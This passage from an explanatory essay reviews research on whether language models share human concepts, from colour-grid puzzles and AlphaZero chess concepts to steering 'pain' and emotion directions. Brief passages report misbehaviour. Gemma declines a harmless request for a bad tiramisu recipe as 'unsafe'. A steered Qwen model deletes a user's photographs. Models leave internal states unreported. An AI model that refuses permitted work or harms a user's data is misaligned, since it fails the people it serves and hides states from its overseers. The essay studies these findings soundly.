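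Another test is whether a system extends a new property by kind or by resemblance. Suppose we say that all birds have a made-up enzyme. A person who reasons by kind will expect penguins to have it and bats not to, even though a bat in flight looks more like a typical bird than a penguin does. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) studies such inferences in models. According to the paper, the method may not suit abstract concepts such as *love*, or improvised ones such as *things you would pack for a camping trip*, because they may not fit into a hierarchy of kinds.

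Passing many such tests is the best behavioural evidence that a model's concept has the same extension as ours across all possible cases. If the model fails on a case where nearly all people agree, the extensions differ, provided that the model understood the question. If people are divided on a case, the model's disagreement with some of them shows very little.

### New rules from three examples

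How a system extends a new concept reveals its inductive biases, as in Imel and Zaslavsky's study of made-up colour names. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested this with puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows three grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to new grids. One rule is to recolour the lines inside a container. The researchers wrote a program to generate 100 new puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as *inside and outside*, *count* and *same and different*. Because the puzzles were new, models couldn't have memorised the answers, as they might have done with an earlier set that had been public since 2023.

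The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the test grids, including 83 per cent of those for *center* but only 33 per cent of those for *count*. But each puzzle had ten test grids, and no model solved all ten for more than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

A low score on all ten grids is partly what we should expect from an imperfect solver. A model with an independent 63 per cent chance on each grid would get all ten right only about 1 per cent of the time. A score near 24 per cent would therefore mean that correct answers cluster in certain puzzles, and that the model has probably learned some rules properly. For many other puzzles, it seems to have learned something that works on some grids and fails on others, like the person who means quus by "plus".

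The researchers tested only models whose weights anyone can download, and none in the main comparison was close to the best available. Qwen3-32B solved 10.5 per cent of the grids, while Qwen3.5-27B, a slightly smaller model from the next generation, solved six times as many. We therefore can't treat these scores as the limits of current AI.

The comparison with people is also incomplete. The study doesn't report how many of the new puzzles people can solve, and the models read the grids as rows of numbers, while people would normally see a picture. The scoring counted one wrong cell as a complete failure. Someone who understood the rule could easily miscolour a square, so failing one grid is weak evidence against a shared concept. Failing several grids in the same systematic way would be stronger evidence.

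Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations grouped the puzzles more by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement, than by concepts such as *inside and outside*. A person who sorted the puzzles into the 16 concepts matched the researchers' labels 96.75 per cent of the time. However, that person chose from a list of the concepts, and without the list might also have grouped the puzzles by what happens to the objects.

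If a model extends new rules in colour puzzles as people do, that is evidence that the model and people would apply those rules to the same unfamiliar cases and have similar inductive biases. The puzzles provide little evidence about shared content, because a solver can treat the colours as meaningless numbers.

### Changing a representation and following the effects

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so researchers also intervene inside the network. Suppose they could change a model's representation of lemons so that it treated them as sweet. If the model uses that one representation whenever lemons come up, its recipes, taste descriptions and advice on substitutes should all change. If it uses a separate mechanism for each kind of question, its answer to "Are lemons sour?" might change while its recipes stay the same.

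In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses its human-like arrangement of concepts or merely contains it. They again had a model, this time Llama 3.1 70B, name things from descriptions after a few examples. In the middle and later layers, they found a "conceptual subspace", their term for a limited set of directions that held this arrangement.

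The researchers then replaced the description with a different one, which made the right word much less likely, and restored only the part of the model's activity that lay in the conceptual subspace. At the best layer, this recovered 98 per cent of the lost log-probability. Restoring a random subspace of the same size recovered far less. Removing the conceptual subspace more than halved the probability of the right word at the layers where it mattered most, but the model could still partly do the task, so it must have had other ways to reach the answer.

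In the most informative step, the researchers measured the difference between two concepts while the model was working from one set of examples. They then rotated that difference to fit a second set and added it while the model was working from that set. This shifted the model's prediction from one word to the other almost as strongly as a difference measured in the second context. The relation between the two concepts therefore played the same role in both contexts. The researchers found similar effects in a few other tasks, such as naming a country's capital, but they did not check whether changing one concept affects every use of a word.

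*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) comes closer to that test. It describes experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Replacing the model's internal representation of a country changed its answer when asked which country it was, and could also change its answer to a separate question about the capital. How well this worked depended on how the researchers made the change and which parts of the representation they replaced.

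A good intervention should also leave other concepts unchanged. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the best method for turning one concept into another in Llama 3.1 8B had a success score of 0.56, and it changed 21 per cent of the answers about a third concept that should have stayed the same. So if an intervention fails to change other uses of a word, or changes the wrong ones, the problem may be the intervention rather than the model's concepts.

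*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers edited a model's definition of a concept and then checked its judgements about particular instances. Those judgements often didn't change to match the new definition. In a later study, supplying the new definition from an external memory worked better than some other methods. According to the paper, these failures to update concern the particular models and editing methods tested, so they don't show what models in general can do.

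If many uses of a word shift together, the model has something that works as a concept, with its own conceptual role. If they shift as they would in a person, that supports a structural match with the human concept and gives some evidence about the concept's basis, which is part of having the same content. The shifts don't show what the representation is about, since changing one entry in the warehouse clerk's records could also affect every related order.

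People don't always revise their related judgements when they learn something new either. Someone who learns that a tomato is botanically a fruit will probably still leave it out of a fruit salad. Researchers can't edit a person's representation of a tomato as they can a network's, so the nearest human comparison is to teach people something new and see which of their other judgements change.

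## What depends on whether concepts are shared

If a system's concept of fruit differs slightly from ours, the consequences may be minor, such as a tomato in a fruit salad. Differences matter more for words such as "harm", "consent" and "cruel", which people use to tell AI systems what to avoid. A system could fully obey the instruction "never be cruel" according to its own concept of cruelty and still do things that we would call cruel.

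### Working out what someone wants

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system has to share people's concepts before it can share their values. In the paper's example, someone waiting to cross a road stands in the bike lane. An observer who doesn't consider that the person may be unaware of the lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

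Their model builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring people's goals from their actions. An observer sees a series of actions $\zeta$ and considers possible reward functions $R$, which say how much the person values each outcome. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(R\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R)\,P(R)$$

The standard method assumes that the person plans more or less optimally, using a correct picture $T$ of what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues allow for a simplified picture $\tilde T$, called a construal, which might leave out the bike lane. The observer then has to infer the construal as well as the goals:

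$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

We can add invented numbers to another of their examples. Alice wants coffee on three days, each in a different part of town, and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. On two of the days she can reach the bakery only through a building that looks locked but isn't. She goes to the restaurant on those two days and to the bakery on the third. Suppose two observers start out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either place, and expect her to choose the one she likes less 10 per cent of the time when she thinks she can reach both. An observer who assumes she knows the buildings are unlocked will be 90 per cent confident that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who thinks she is equally likely to know or not know will be 83 per cent confident that she prefers the bakery.

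Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much reward a system can lose by ignoring construals:

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

Here $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma$ is the weight each step's reward gets relative to the previous step's. The last term is the largest disagreement between the two pictures about what an action $a$ leads to in a situation $s$. When $\gamma$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ rises from 90 to 9,900, so a mistake about one action can cause a large loss in a long plan. This is the worst case, though, and a poor guide to the typical loss.

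A test of the idea used mazes in which some walls had easily overlooked gaps. In the hardest case, a simulated walker ignored the gaps and could reach its preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method identified the wrong goal with high confidence, while the method that also inferred the walker's construal of the maze identified the right one.

A hundred people then watched the same routes and judged what each walker had noticed and preferred. In the hardest case 70 per cent got the preference right, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the new method and 0.76 with the standard one, although four cases are very few for a correlation. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might overlook the gaps, so the experiment shows that people can reason about what others have noticed, but not that they do so unprompted.

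### Whether concepts have to come first

The observer in these mazes already has the concept of a gap but wrongly assumes that the walker has noticed the gaps too. Several of the paper's other examples also concern missing facts more than missing concepts, such as a driver who doesn't see a car in the blind spot. To avoid these mistakes, a system has to know how a person sees the situation but doesn't have to see it the same way. A doctor can work out what Burge's patient wants without sharing his mistake about arthritis.

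Cases where the system itself has the wrong concept better support the claim in the paper's title. Suppose a system has learned to recognise cruelty by angry wording. It would handle most cases correctly but miss a politely worded humiliation, and making it more strongly opposed to cruelty wouldn't fix this.

One reply is that training on human judgements may align concepts and values together. When raters mark down a cruel joke, the model gets information about both what counts as cruel and how much people object to cruelty. The method that did well in the mazes supports this reply, since it inferred construals and goals from the same actions. Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction tuning goes with more human-like similarity judgements, but this adds only weak support.

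But learning both together can leave it unclear which of them the system has got right. Alice might go to the restaurant because she likes fast food, or because she likes the bakery but doesn't know the way in. Similarly, a model that gives a patient a blunt diagnosis might not count bluntness as cruel, or might count it as cruel but justified. Raters who approve of the answer can't tell which, and the difference could matter in another case. More varied judgements would help, as Alice's trip to the bakery did. The reply is therefore convincing for situations like those raters see, but less so for unusual ones.

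### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Machines may also have concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in its network that they could teach to top players.

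AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers assumed that it prefers one because of some concept, and that a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity represents that concept. If $z_t^+$ is the activity at step $t$ of the chosen continuation and $z_t^-$ the activity at the same step of a worse one, they solved

$$\min\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every } t\le T$$

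The direction must therefore score the chosen continuation at least as high as the alternative at every step. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the entries in $v$, favours directions that use only a few of the network's values. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

The researchers then checked whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions and apply it to new ones. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently account for those concepts better than human games did.

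Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper doesn't report which player got which score.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
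|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. All four players improved, but there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the improvement could partly reflect a better sense of AlphaZero's general style, or easier puzzles in the second set. The researchers did make this comparison when teaching the weaker network, and the concept's own examples worked better than random ones.

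The novelty of the concepts is also debatable. One of them led AlphaZero to gain space by advancing a pawn near its own king, which players usually avoid. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's four moves beforehand and two afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. For example, it gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces, and more to space and activity. In Gärdenfors's terms, this seems more like a difference in weights than a missing dimension.

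### New words for machine concepts

A chess concept can be taught with positions on a board, but other machine concepts may be harder to show with examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for them. They worry that if we use our own word for a machine's concept, we will assume the two are the same. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call its concept *sentiment*$_M$, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours.

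Some researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word, *good*$_M$, to elicit answers like those Gemma scored highest. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" *good*$_M$, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" *good*$_M$. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not *good*$_M$, Gemma declined to provide "unsafe or inappropriate" recipes, probably because it tends to give refusals low scores. A person asked for a bad recipe would be more likely to write one with a flaw, such as leaving out the sugar.

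Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found a more surprising difference in a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained a new word to make Gemma give one-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models presumably use "lack" normally in conversation, so their fluency would not reveal this effect.

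One objection is that we don't need new words for machine concepts if we can describe them in ordinary ones. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are cumbersome, as we would find if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one. The follow-up gives the objection some support. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the intended behaviour, while Gemma's own English descriptions of the words closed 83 per cent. But people had chosen those concepts, so it isn't surprising that English could describe them.

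Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve. According to the proposal, superhuman systems are likely to widen it. Its examples are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But neither is a language model, so they may be a poor guide to systems that learn from human writing.

### What a model could mean by "pain"

When a language model says it is in pain, its word "pain" could express our concept or one it has learned only from descriptions. The word could also express a concept of some state of the model's own.

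Many philosophers think we can't have certain concepts without having had the experiences they are about. *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (Ball 2009) discusses this view using Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something. Defenders of the view say she gains a concept of red that she couldn't have had in the room.

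Ball replies that Mary had our concept all along. After leaving, she can truthfully say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." She now knows the very thing she used to wonder about, so both thoughts must involve the same concept. Like Burge's patient, she can have that concept through other speakers. Ball says the same of "Pain-Mary", who has never felt pain but can talk about it and accept correction from people who have. Torin Alter objects that Mary has the concept but hasn't mastered it. Ball replies in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* that no appeal to mastery will rescue the view.

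Functionalists could agree with Ball for a different reason, if a concept's role in thought and speech is enough for having it. But the relevant role might include more than thought and speech. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whom Ball quotes, thinks that someone with the full concept of red must be disposed to apply it on seeing something red. By the same standard, someone with the full concept of pain would have to be disposed to apply it when in pain.

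These views have different implications for a model's reports:

- If the concept requires experience, a model that has never felt pain can't use our concept to say that it is in pain. A genuine use of the concept would show that the model had felt pain, but a model that had learned only descriptions could write the same sentence.
- If a role in thought and speech is enough, the model's sentence can mean what ours does. But Pain-Mary could also say "I'm in pain", and she would be wrong, so having the concept isn't evidence of having the feeling.

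On either view, the report is good evidence only if the model makes it because of the state it describes.

A model's reports of pain can't establish that it shares our concept of pain, because a model trained on human descriptions of pain could produce them in any case. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) also notes that it is easy to get models to deny being conscious, and suggests that reports of consciousness would be stronger evidence if they came from a system that had never trained on talk about it. Denials can be just as uninformative when training has taught a model to give them. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of several models that deny being sentient and found no evidence that the denials were untruthful. Even a truthful denial might only mean that the model has no state it can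 recognise as matching our word.

### States that models don't report

Researchers can look for such states inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its internal activity to find a direction for each emotion. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while Claude read about an activity increased its preference for that activity, and strengthening the "hostile" direction reduced it. The researchers stress that this doesn't imply that Claude feels emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) goes further and argues that Claude only represents emotion concepts, because these representations don't narrow its attention or change its motivation as emotions do in people.

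Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction in 25 models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Activity along it was higher when a user insulted or manipulated the model than when the user was suffering, and lowest when the user was in physical pain, for example from a broken arm. Strengthening the direction made models write about worthlessness and failure but hardly mention a body. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that simple word statistics reproduce some but not all of the results. So the state only partly resembles human pain, and *pain*$_M$ might be a safer name.

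Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether models can report this state. He added the pain direction while three models did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never chose pain in 2,880 trials. When he kept the direction active while the models answered, at about the strength used in the original study, they still named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of trials.

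The state was still present and still affected behaviour. A simple classifier could tell it apart from sadness in the models' internal activity with at least 98 per cent accuracy. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain direction and in 16 to 29 per cent with the sadness direction.

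Either this state isn't pain, in which case the models were right not to call it that, or their word "pain" isn't connected to their own states as ours is. The second possibility resembles Ball's variation on Mary's story, in which Marianna leaves the black-and-white room for one with unlabelled splashes of paint. She knows a great deal about red and is looking at it, but can't tell which colour it is. These models are small and old by current standards. Ferrara cites earlier research in which more capable models sometimes detected and named concepts that researchers had added to their activity.

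The forum post *LLMs might have subjective experiences, but no concepts for them* suggests training models to express their internal states. Ferrara showed that this is possible for the pain direction. After extra training, the two smaller models reported it correctly in every new task, although the skill transferred poorly to states they hadn't been trained on. Because he also taught them which word to use, their reports show that the state is present but don't show that "pain" is the right name for it.
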